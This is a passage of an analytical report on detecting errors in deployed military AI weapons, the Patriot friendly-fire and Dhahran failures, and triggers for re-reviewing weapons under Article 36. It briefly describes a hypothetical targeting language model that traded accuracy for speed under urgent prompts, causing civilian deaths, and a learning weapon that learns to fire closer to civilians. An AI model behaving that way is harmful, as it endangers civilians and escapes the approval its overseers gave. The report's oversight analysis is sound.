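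Tuning a weapon for one theatre can make it perform worse in another. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that repeated adjustment to a narrow setting can degrade performance even in environments that the training data covered. They add that such failures are hard to detect because the models are partly opaque. A weapon's good record in one region is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform in another.

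Automatic detectors can catch some of these changes, given enough data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others from different places and sources. One model's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent. Detectors that compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 images with a reference set generally caught the shift more often as the batches grew. Detectors that judged one image at a time did badly, with false-positive rates between 83 and 88 percent at a true-positive rate of 95 percent. A drone could not rely on such a detector to call off an attack in flight, but a developer has time to wait for a batch of images.

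Small batches cause false alarms as well. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The Population Stability Index, a widely used measure, raised an alarm on all 30 days when it had 50 records a day, and on fewer than two days on average when it had 200. Another detector gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly every change that Singh introduced. The data were income records, and Singh reports a large benefit from a statistical correction where the tables show none, so the finer comparisons need repeating. The problem with small batches is still likely to affect weapons monitoring, and the ten units in the example make only ten engagements a day between them.

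Even a correct drift alarm doesn't measure how many errors the weapon is making. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that input drift correlates only weakly with loss of performance. Researchers have tried to estimate the loss directly. One method uses images with known labels to set a confidence threshold, then estimates the model's accuracy as the share of new images that exceed it. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), Yu, Li and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 datasets. Most did well on artificially corrupted images, but the methods generally failed on natural changes such as new camera locations or backgrounds.

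Part of the problem is that a model can be overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a tool that corrects a model's confidence scores separately for each class of object before using them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that uses disagreement between predictions to flag harmful changes and ignore harmless ones, although its detection rates varied between runs. Neither approach would help much in Kwik's case if the software was consistently and confidently wrong about the garment.

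More work has gone into detecting and measuring drift, which can be done with available data, than into dealing with missing true outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry literature, counts 15 reports of missing true outcomes as a problem and 8 attempts to address it. For detecting and measuring drift, it counts 9 reports and 18 attempts.

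A force should therefore use drift alarms to decide which engagements to verify next. It should also keep verifying its random sample, or the alarms will bias its estimate of the error rate, just as complaints do.

### Near misses

A near miss is an engagement in which the weapon would have hit the wrong target if something had not intervened, such as an operator cancelling the attack or the warhead failing. Under US Army doctrine, which Kwik cites, units are already expected to learn from near misses as well as from actual civilian casualties.

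Counting the wrong attacks that operators stop makes a fault easier to detect. Suppose operators supervise the drones and stop two wrong attacks for every one that gets through. Including the stopped attacks roughly triples the share of errors, from 1 to 3 percent for a drone that performs as approved and from 3 to 9 percent in the troubled region. With 60 verified cases and an alarm at five errors, the force would detect the problem about 64 percent of the time, with 3 percent false alarms. A rule that counted only completed strikes, with a similar false-alarm rate, would detect it 27 percent of the time. Stopped attacks are also easier to verify, because the operator was looking at the object and it is still there.

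Counts of near misses can also mislead. More cancelled attacks may mean that the software has got worse or that operators have become more careful, and operators sometimes cancel attacks on genuine targets. More seriously, nobody can intervene when a drone has no radio link, so a fleet could record many near misses in supervised mode and none in autonomous mode, even though both modes use the same software.

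### Sorting the causes

Once the pooled reports point to a fault, the best way to start finding out what kind it is is to replay the stored sensor image through the same software version. If the software makes the same mistake, engineers can vary one thing at a time. In the drone case, they would change the clothing, then the viewing angle, and find that the error occurs only when the two are combined. If the replay gives the correct label, the more likely causes are a damaged camera, the wrong software version or a setting at launch.

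*Beyond Benchmarks* also tested whether software could find such patterns across many images. The software grouped pictures by their surroundings, and a language model described each group. On photographs of dogs, this revealed a small group of blurred, cluttered pictures in which accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 90 percent overall. On the Ukrainian footage, the groups mostly matched the three videos, and the description of the worst group did not mention the poor quality of its images. Human analysts will have to find these patterns for now, at least in military images.

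Operators can cause errors without breaking any rule they know of. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) recall that the American system Maven began as a video-analysis tool and that operators experimented with it until it became a targeting tool. Similarly, a unit that takes an anti-tank drone from open steppe into a town will see more errors even though the drone has not changed, and the launch records would show the move.

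Intelligence errors are harder to see in the weapon's data. The software may correctly recognise a type of lorry that the enemy uses, but attack one that now delivers bread. A replay would show the correct label, so only information from the ground would reveal the mistake. Retraining the recognition software would not fix the error, which was in the intelligence about how the lorry was being used.

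Errors caused by enemy deception, unlike those from an ordinary fault, are likely to begin suddenly and among units that face the same opponent. Kwik notes that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender can counter only the ones it knows about. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that if a weapon learns in the field, an adversary can also create weaknesses in how it adapts by distorting what it observes. An ordinary fault stays the same while the developer works on it, but an enemy who notices that a trick has stopped working will try another.

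Many cases will not fit one category. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers under pressure wrote urgently worded requests to a language model that advised on targets. The model responded to the urgency by putting speed before accuracy, and many of the targets the officers then approved turned out to be civilian. Both the software and the officers contributed to the errors. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine the model, data, interfaces, operators, command structure and pace of operations together.

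An incident form could borrow its labels from *TRACE* (2026), a set of 1,918 task records into which researchers inserted deviations. Each record has separate labels for the type of deviation, the part of the system where it surfaced and who was acting at the time. A human taking over control is a separate type. With labels like these, an analyst could record that bad intelligence surfaced as a bad targeting decision. Because the deviations are artificial, they cannot show which causes are common in war.

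The form must also accept "unknown" as a cause, and every misidentification should stay in the pooled count, whatever explanation the unit gives. If units remove the errors they think they can explain, an alarm set at two misidentifications may never go off.

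## Two Patriot failures and what happened to the warnings

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed in two wars after people had noticed what was wrong with it. In 1991 a battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and, usually, eight launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s defence against nuclear missiles. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that units should not use automatic mode. This changed with the Gulf War, because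 ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception.

### How a clock error hid a missile

On 25 February 1991, a Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, investigated why the Patriot battery there had not engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

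When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next. It then processes only the echoes from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth, and one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

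$$0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100\ldots_2$$

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut this string short. GAO's figures match a cut after 23 binary places, which makes every tenth of a second too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, so the error grows to

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343\ \text{seconds}$$

GAO's distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At that speed it covers 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds, which is how far off the range gate was.

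| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The error would have mattered much less in the war Patriot's designers planned for. They expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. By the same arithmetic, eight hours of running would shift the range gate by about 18 metres for a target at that speed. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept Patriots running in permanent positions and used them against Scud missiles, which flew about three times as fast.

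### The Israeli warning

Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders decided not to use them because they believed a recorder could make the system shut down unexpectedly. GAO does not say whether they were right. Israeli commanders used recorders on the Patriots they controlled and gave the data to the US Army.

On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials there told GAO that Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Army officials did not make this calculation from the Israeli data before the strike.

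Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. But they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, five days after the Israeli data arrived.

On 21 February the project office sent a message warning Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. The office promised a software change but did not say how long was too long. Officials later said they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detail.

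Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud came in on 25 February, so its crew must have last restarted it around 21 February, the day of the message. It passed the 20-hour limit about a day later. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February. Army officials said delivery took ten days because it took time to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

The crew could have removed the error without the new software by switching the system off and on again, which reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Three restarts a day would have taken less than five minutes, whereas installing each software change took a battery out of action for an hour or two. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the radar pointed at the right place.

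A Patriot that tracked a Scud did not always destroy it, so the soldiers might have died anyway. Sherman (2003), in *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War*, gives estimated success rates of up to 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel, and acknowledges a dispute over what counted as an interception. Sherman's account is admiring and based largely on interviews with five senior managers.

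The developer's side of the loop could work well. Scuds tended to break up as they fell, filling the screens with false targets, and engineers at the project office and at Raytheon, the manufacturer, changed the software to deal with this while the attacks continued. GAO counted six software modifications during the conflict. The engineers were much better at learning about Scuds than at learning how their own side's crews used the system.

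### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge to check whether it was friendly but got no reply, and the crew fired in what they took to be self-defence. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

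According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

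Several other things also had to go wrong. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, so it did not answer Mode 4, the encrypted challenge. The crew had no cockpit warning of the fault. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted alternative that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters; people still made the decision to fire.

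The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British summary. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew with a minute could follow a rule to wait and look again, but it's hard to see how a crew with less than ten seconds could.

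Investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. This is compatible with the British findings, but someone who read only the American summary would think the transponder needed fixing and see no reason to change Patriot's criteria.

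### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before anything fired. However, the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

According to Hawley, radar interference on 2 April created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But a battery in automatic mode needed only a ready launcher to fire, and it fired. Keeping launchers out of ready status was a safeguard that worked only if the officer remembered which mode the batteries were in. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker but found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

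Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks for weeks. Riggs, who had been embedded with the battalion involved, reported this for a Dallas television station in *Blue On Blue* (2004). Before the invasion, Riggs watched an officer write daily reports about them, which the officer said went to higher command. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the tracks for practice.

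A battery in Jordan had the same trouble before the war. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing the experience could have reduced the problem. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper (Douglas, 2003), also reports that Patriot sites in the theatre did not share information about anomalies, and that information did not flow between Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. One battalion did send reports up the chain, but they did not produce a fix.

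Some of Riggs's most striking claims rest on unnamed sources. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made it nearly impossible to reconstruct the shooting accurately. Riggs also reports that a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the second F/A-18 in the flight change to a missile symbol on its display, received an order to launch, and held fire while its officers checked the flight data. If that is true, a crew with enough time could tell the aircraft from a missile using the data already on its console.

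### What exercises and tests had already shown

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It also found that the Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board's task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

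Others had documented the problem too. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that the share of aircraft positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region was too low. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems in distinguishing friend from foe.

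Patriot's classification errors had turned up in a series of operational tests, according to Hawley. Developers did not fully correct them in software upgrades, and operators' training and procedures did not cover them. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could. Instead, crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against the way the Army was using automation, and raised the issue with the people who developed the system and its training, but "got nowhere". After the shootings, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation said the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account, so it deserves some caution, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about excessive automation.

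The scale of the war made even rare errors dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot batteries, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce three errors on average. No exercise could have been large enough to rule out errors that rare, but the exercises had already shown that identification was bad.

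### What changed afterwards

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request authorisation. By luck, no more ballistic missiles arrived. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

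The technical repairs took longer. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalions and software that better identified and classified airborne objects. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that crews check their identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's main actions.

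Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested software meant to fix many of these problems. Even so, the request to release that software mostly left out the problems with operators' performance and training. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

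Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its investigation of the F/A-18 shooting because its commander had asked for a review of the findings. In the Tornado case, by contrast, American and British investigators shared evidence openly with each other.

### Which link failed

| Step | Dhahran, 1991 | Friendly aircraft, 2003 |
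|---|---|---|
| Record | Israeli recorders captured the error; American commanders declined to use theirs | Tests and exercises documented the weaknesses; the recorders of the battalion that hit the F/A-18 reportedly did not work |
| Detect | The project office confirmed the fault within days | Crews saw false tracks, but sites did not compare notes |
| Restrict | The message to crews gave no limit in hours | Launchers went to standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode |
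| Repair | Five days to release, ten more to reach Dhahran | Known identification problems persisted for about a decade |
| Approve again | Army engineers ran an endurance test after the war | Similar errors appeared in tests of the new software |

The main failure in 1991 was in the restriction on running time. The project office had evidence of the fault and a software repair, and the crew could have protected itself by rebooting the system, but the warning message didn't specify how many hours the system could safely run. Delivering the repair faster would also have helped.

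People had documented the identification problems for years before the 2003 failure, but no one with the authority to fix them had made it a priority. The hurried restriction after the Tornado shootdown then introduced a new way to fire by mistake.

The table has no row for the decision to re-review because GAO, the British summary and the Defense Science Board's summary do not mention one. A legal reviewer might have had little to say about a clock error, but should have wanted to know that an ordinary descent could meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, because those criteria defined what Patriot would treat as a target.

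### How far this applies to machine learning

The Dhahran fault was unusually easy to deal with once someone had found it, because Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written. The error grew at a constant rate while the system ran, so a single measurement was enough to calculate how long it could run safely. GAO could check the Army's correction by doing the key calculations itself.

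If a neural network mistakes a pattern of clothing for a weapon from one angle, that error doesn't grow predictably with running time, as Patriot's clock error did. The network's developer may not know where the safe limit is and would have to estimate it from many verified outcomes. Restarting the weapon would not help, because the network would reload the same weights. The British board could criticise Patriot's criteria because engineers had written them down, but finding out what a network accepts as a missile requires testing it with examples.

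Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks in Kuwait, even though the system ran on ordinary code. Written rules do not guarantee that anyone understands what happens when several radars, a network and a crew interact.

Hawley objects to the idea that better technology makes the Patriot experience irrelevant, and sees the same overconfidence in claims about self-driving cars. Hawley's strongest evidence is about human operators. People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and a poorly trained crew leaves an automated system effectively unsupervised. I see no reason to expect machine learning to change that.

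The Defense Science Board's remedy applies less well to drones. The board wanted operators to have more control over what a Patriot battery did, but no operator can control a drone that has lost its radio link. Any restriction has to be in place before launch, and the people who set it need to know how units actually use the weapon. The project office in Huntsville was wrong about how units used the Patriot.

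## When new information should reopen the legal review

A weapon's legal approval stays in force until the state reopens the review. In the Patriot cases, engineers, commanders and investigators all had evidence that a legal reviewer could have used. Whether such evidence leads to a new review depends partly on which reasons the state accepts. These may include a change to the weapon, a change in how or where forces use it, or new knowledge of how it has always behaved. Most published rules cover changes to the weapon, but few cover new knowledge.

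### The published triggers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to a "new" weapon but does not define the word. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006) sets out the ICRC's broad reading. An existing weapon counts as new if someone modifies it in a way that alters its function, or modifies it after it has passed a review. A state should also review a weapon it is buying for the first time, even if other armies have had it for years. The same applies to an old weapon, even an unmodified one, if a treaty the state has just joined may affect the weapon's legality.

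Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), "any change in a systems' use or capability" triggers a legal review. Australia told other governments in 2018 that it reviews adaptations and modifications of existing weapons. Its 2024 guide extended the review of autonomous weapons to their whole life, including their time in service.

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has a more detailed clause, which Kwik quotes, on variants of weapons that officials have already approved. A variant needs a new "senior review" if it differs substantially from the approved weapon in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and the difference takes it outside what officials approved. The senior review is a decision by high-ranking Pentagon officials and is separate from the lawyers' review.

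Belgium and Norway can require a new legal review even if the weapon has not been modified. Under a Belgian order of 2002, a weapon goes back to the review committee if relevant new information emerges after the committee has dealt with the file, and a 2018 procedure has a similar rule. Norway's 2003 directive requires a legal reassessment if circumstances later change significantly. Lawand cites both countries to support a broader recommendation that states carry out a new review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, "both during and after the procurement process". The wording of the Belgian clause does not limit it to information that arises during development, although Kwik reads it that way.

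It is unclear whether anyone follows that recommendation. Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision, pointed out in April 2016 that states were not obliged to revisit a review after deployment, and that there was no evidence any had done so. States keep most reviews secret, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that re-reviews don't happen. Without that evidence, nobody outside government can say how the Belgian clause works in practice.

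### Changes in the weapon and changes in what people know

Kwik distinguishes two kinds of change that might call for a re-review. In a factual transformation, the weapon or its surroundings change, as when a developer retrains the software, winter comes, or the enemy adopts a new disguise. In an epistemic transformation, people learn something new about the weapon, though neither it nor its surroundings have changed.

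Kwik's hypothetical drones, whose clothing fault predated fielding, are an example of the second kind. A clause about modifications would not have sent them back to the reviewers, however many civilians died, because nobody had modified them. "Freezing" the software at fielding, which some experts recommend for learning systems, would have preserved the fault.

States have a reason for writing their clauses this way. As Kwik acknowledges, a state would not ordinarily reassess the legality of a rocket because one malfunctioned in freak weather. It would treat the malfunction as an accident and the approval as sound. That reasoning fails when the cause is software that every copy of the weapon shares, because the same conditions will produce the same error again.

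A re-review does not have to end in a ban. Kwik thinks reviewers would probably still find the drones capable of lawful use, and might add a condition that keeps them out of regions where people wear the pattern. But Kwik thinks it would be reasonable to revoke approval of the hypothetical language model that put speed before accuracy when officers wrote to it urgently, because a model that can infer urgency from a message might also react to anger or desperation in ways nobody has tested.

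Under Kwik's proposed "iterative review", every approval would be provisional. The reviewer would certify a reasonable belief based on the evidence available, the force would keep collecting data from deployments without waiting for complaints, and the reviewer would revise the approval as the data came in. Kwik says drug certification and commercial software already work this way. Article 36 and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic also examined European Union and British rules on medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and less-lethal police weapons. Based on these rules, they suggested that weapons reviews would benefit from a procedure for further review when new evidence of harm appears.

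A trigger based on knowledge is hard to apply because almost every engagement produces some new information. The Belgian clause requires the information to be relevant but, as Lawand quotes it, does not specify how much is enough. If every alarm under the two-error rule for ten pooled units reopened the review, lawyers would re-examine a sound weapon more than once a year on average.

Somebody also has to tell the reviewer about new information. Lawand recommends requiring every authority responsible for studying, developing, acquiring, modifying or adopting a weapon to submit it for review. This leaves out the units that use the weapon, which are often the first to see a fault. Lawand adds that the reviewing authority could have the power to open a case on its own initiative, as it does in Norway and Sweden. The reviewer would need to see incident reports to make much use of that power.

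### How large a change must be

Even where a rule clearly covers modifications, lawyers disagree about which ones require a new review. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that do not alter a tool's operational effects. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) suggests using the same standard for AI systems, but acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

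Buchan (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that only a material change makes an existing weapon "new", so states do not have to review AI weapons continuously. In Buchan's examples, a state needs a new review if engineers alter software that defends its own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks, but not if they make a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel.

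The effects of retraining a classifier, the part of the software that labels objects, are hard to judge because its errors can change while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each mislabel 50 of 1,000 test images, but only ten of those images are the same. A summary report would show 95 percent accuracy both times, even though the new version gets 40 images wrong that the old one got right. If the old errors were mostly missed tanks and the new ones are mostly tractors labelled as tanks, the change matters a great deal to civilians. The developer has to compare the two versions image by image before anyone can tell whether the change is material, so much of the technical work of a re-review comes before the decision to hold one.

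Small changes can also add up. Kwik notes that software may change intangibly and incrementally. If ten updates each raise the rate of false recognitions by 0.2 percentage points, a rate that started at 1 percent reaches 3 percent, but a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one sees ten minor changes. The American clause avoids this problem, at least on paper, because its baseline for a variant is the weapon that officials approved.

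Goussac and Liivoja raise the same problem in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* for systems that companies supply as a service and keep updating. They ask when a modification makes such a system new enough to need another review, but leave the question open.

Lawyers who review cyber weapons have dealt with frequent modification for longer than those who review autonomous weapons. A cyber tool is often built for one operation or target and may need changes during the fighting. States have responded by making reviews less formal. According to a Lieber Institute post, a military lawyer advising the commander may be enough, and Germany reviews cyber tools while planning the operation, together with the precautions the law requires for the attack. The post recommends this as a possible model for AI.

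The model is attractive because a lawyer at the planning table knows the target and the surroundings. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review AI in the field, or access to engineers who do. A mistake in approving a tool built for one target also affects only one operation, whereas a new version of a drone's software may go to every unit that has the drone, and each unit's lawyer would review the same code separately.

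### Weapons that learn between reviews

A weapon that learns in the field changes without anyone deciding to change it. Many lawyers therefore favour periodic reviews after deployment, but these can come too late. If the weapon learns a dangerous behaviour on Monday and the reviewer examines it on Friday, it has operated for four days in a way nobody approved.

Legal scholars have proposed a condition under which periodic reviews would still be consistent with Article 36. Each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything the weapon could reasonably learn before the next review. Call the weapon's legally significant behaviours at review number *k* the set *B*ₖ, the further behaviours it could reasonably learn before the next review *R*ₖ, and the behaviours that the reviewer finds lawful under the approved conditions of use *L*ₖ. The condition is then

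$$B_k \cup R_k \subseteq L_k$$

Everything the weapon does now or might soon learn to do must fall within *R*ₖ, the set of behaviours the reviewer has found lawful. If this is true at every review, and the weapon learns nothing outside *R*ₖ between reviews, the reviewer will have considered every behaviour before the weapon uses it on the battlefield.

The scholars give the example of a weapon that locates and shoots targets. At first it aims straight at a moving vehicle, but with experience it learns to aim slightly ahead. In an invented case, a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 12 metres during a shot's 0.8-second flight, so the weapon learns to aim 12 metres ahead. Suppose the review allowed it to fire only if no civilian was within 100 metres. The lawful set then includes every way of aiming, as long as that condition is met. If the software can adjust only its aim, everything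 it might learn stays inside that set.

Now suppose the software can also adjust the distance. It may learn that vehicles are easier to hit at crossroads, where they slow down, and that it gets more hits if it fires even when people are 60 metres away. The task is still to locate and shoot, but the new behaviour is outside the lawful set.

On this view, a weapon that gets better at a fixed task without raising the risk of unlawful behaviour is merely optimising and, strictly speaking, needs no new review. It does need one if its learning raises the danger to civilians or creates a different kind of danger, even if its task is the same and its hit rate has improved.

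It can be harder than it looks to tell whether a change should reopen the review. A weapon that aims 12 metres ahead of a moving vehicle will hit the road 12 metres ahead of it if the driver brakes. A civilian standing 100 metres in front of the vehicle is then only 88 metres from the explosion. An improvement in aim could breach the distance limit unless the reviewer had required the weapon to measure from the point of aim.

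The condition also means that the faster the software can learn, the sooner the next review is due. If the weapon starts with a limit of 120 metres and its software can shorten that by at most five metres a week, the limit could fall to 100 metres in four weeks, so the next review has to take place by then. Engineers can instead lock the distance so that the software cannot change it. Locking is probably more practical, because a reviewer can rarely list everything a complex network might learn.

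The weak point of the argument is *B*ₖ, the weapon's present behaviour. The condition protects against a weapon that changes after the review, but it assumes that the reviewer already knows how the weapon behaves now. A weapon with frozen software cannot learn, so *R*ₖ is empty and the condition only requires present behaviour to be lawful. Kwik's drones failed to meet even that requirement, without anyone knowing.

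Checks during operation might narrow that gap. Under one proposal, called runtime verification, officials would certify a learning weapon for a limited set of scenarios and acknowledge that the certificate was incomplete. Developers would monitor the weapon continuously in use and report to regulators, who could re-evaluate it and order corrections. These checks work best for rules that a computer can test on its own, such as a boundary on a map or a time limit. A monitor that relies only on the weapon's camera is likely to make the same recognition errors as the weapon.

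### Three test cases

The table applies the wording of each trigger to three cases involving a drone that a state has approved for attacking armoured vehicles on open steppe. In the first, the developer retrains the drone's classifier. In the second, the drone is unchanged, but pooled reports show that it mistakes a common type of farm trailer for a missile launcher. In the third, the drone is unchanged and no one has found a fault, but the army sends it to a wooded region full of villages.

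| Trigger | Retrained classifier | Newly found fault | New region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification that alters function (Lawand's reading of "new") | Yes, if it alters what the drone attacks | No | No |
| New evidence on performance or effects (Lawand's recommendation) | Yes, if tests show a difference | Yes | Only once evidence arrives from the region |
| Change in use or capability (Britain) | Probably | No | Arguable |
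| Adaptation or modification (Australia, 2018) | Yes | No | No |
| Review during service (Australia, 2024) | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not at once | Yes, though perhaps not at once |
| Relevant new information (Belgium) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone reports the move |
| Significant change of circumstances (Norway) | Arguable | Arguable | Probably |
| Variant substantially outside the approval (United States, 2023) | Yes, if the algorithm differs enough | No | Only if the drone counts as a variant |
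| Material change (Buchan) | Depends on its effect | No | Probably not |
| Learning that raises the risk to civilians | Yes, if applied to retraining by the developer | No | Only if the drone learns there |
| Breach found by checks during operation | Only after the new version errs | Yes, if the checks can detect it | Only after the drone errs there |

The rules handle the retrained classifier best. Almost all of them can apply to it, but they differ on how large the effect must be to reopen the review.

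Most rules that tie a new review to modification do not cover the farm trailer case. The British wording might cover it indirectly. If commanders respond to the reports by keeping the drone away from farms, that is arguably a change in use, which would call for a further review. But if they carried on as before, the clause would not apply, so the review would depend on commanders having already acted on the fault.

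The American clause does not clearly require a new review when an army moves an approved weapon to a new region. Kwik praises the clause as more comprehensive because it covers operational changes, and it lists operating environments and targets. But it applies to a "variant" of an approved weapon, and it requires the new review before formal development and again before fielding. An army that ships the same drones to another front is not developing anything, so an official could argue that the clause does not apply. A cautious official would probably apply it anyway.

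In this case, the terms of the original approval may matter more than the trigger. If the review approved the drone only for open steppe, the approval does not cover using it among villages, and the state needs a new decision whatever its re-review clause covers. If the approval did not mention terrain, the same move may not alert anyone to a legal question. At an expert meeting in March 2023, which Buchan cites, participants wanted users and their lawyers to know the conditions for which a weapon had passed its review. Users and lawyers could then tell whether a new situation called for a further review or just ordinary legal advice about an operation.

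Buchan describes how a reviewer might write such conditions. In the example, tests show that an armed, uncrewed vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist of these factors. A checklist like this also makes it easier to notice when a unit has used the vehicle outside the tested conditions.

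### Whether the law requires a second look

A state can adopt any of these triggers as policy. Lawyers disagree about whether international law obliges it to.

The wording of Article 36 suggests that the duty to review a weapon does not continue after fielding. The article requires review in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon and does not mention its use in war. Lawand describes the aim as determining whether a weapon is lawful before it enters a state's arsenal, which supports the same reading. Kwik wants reviews to continue after fielding, but concedes that such a duty is difficult to derive from Article 36 and harder still from customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. Kwik therefore presents iterative review as a recommendation for what the law should become.

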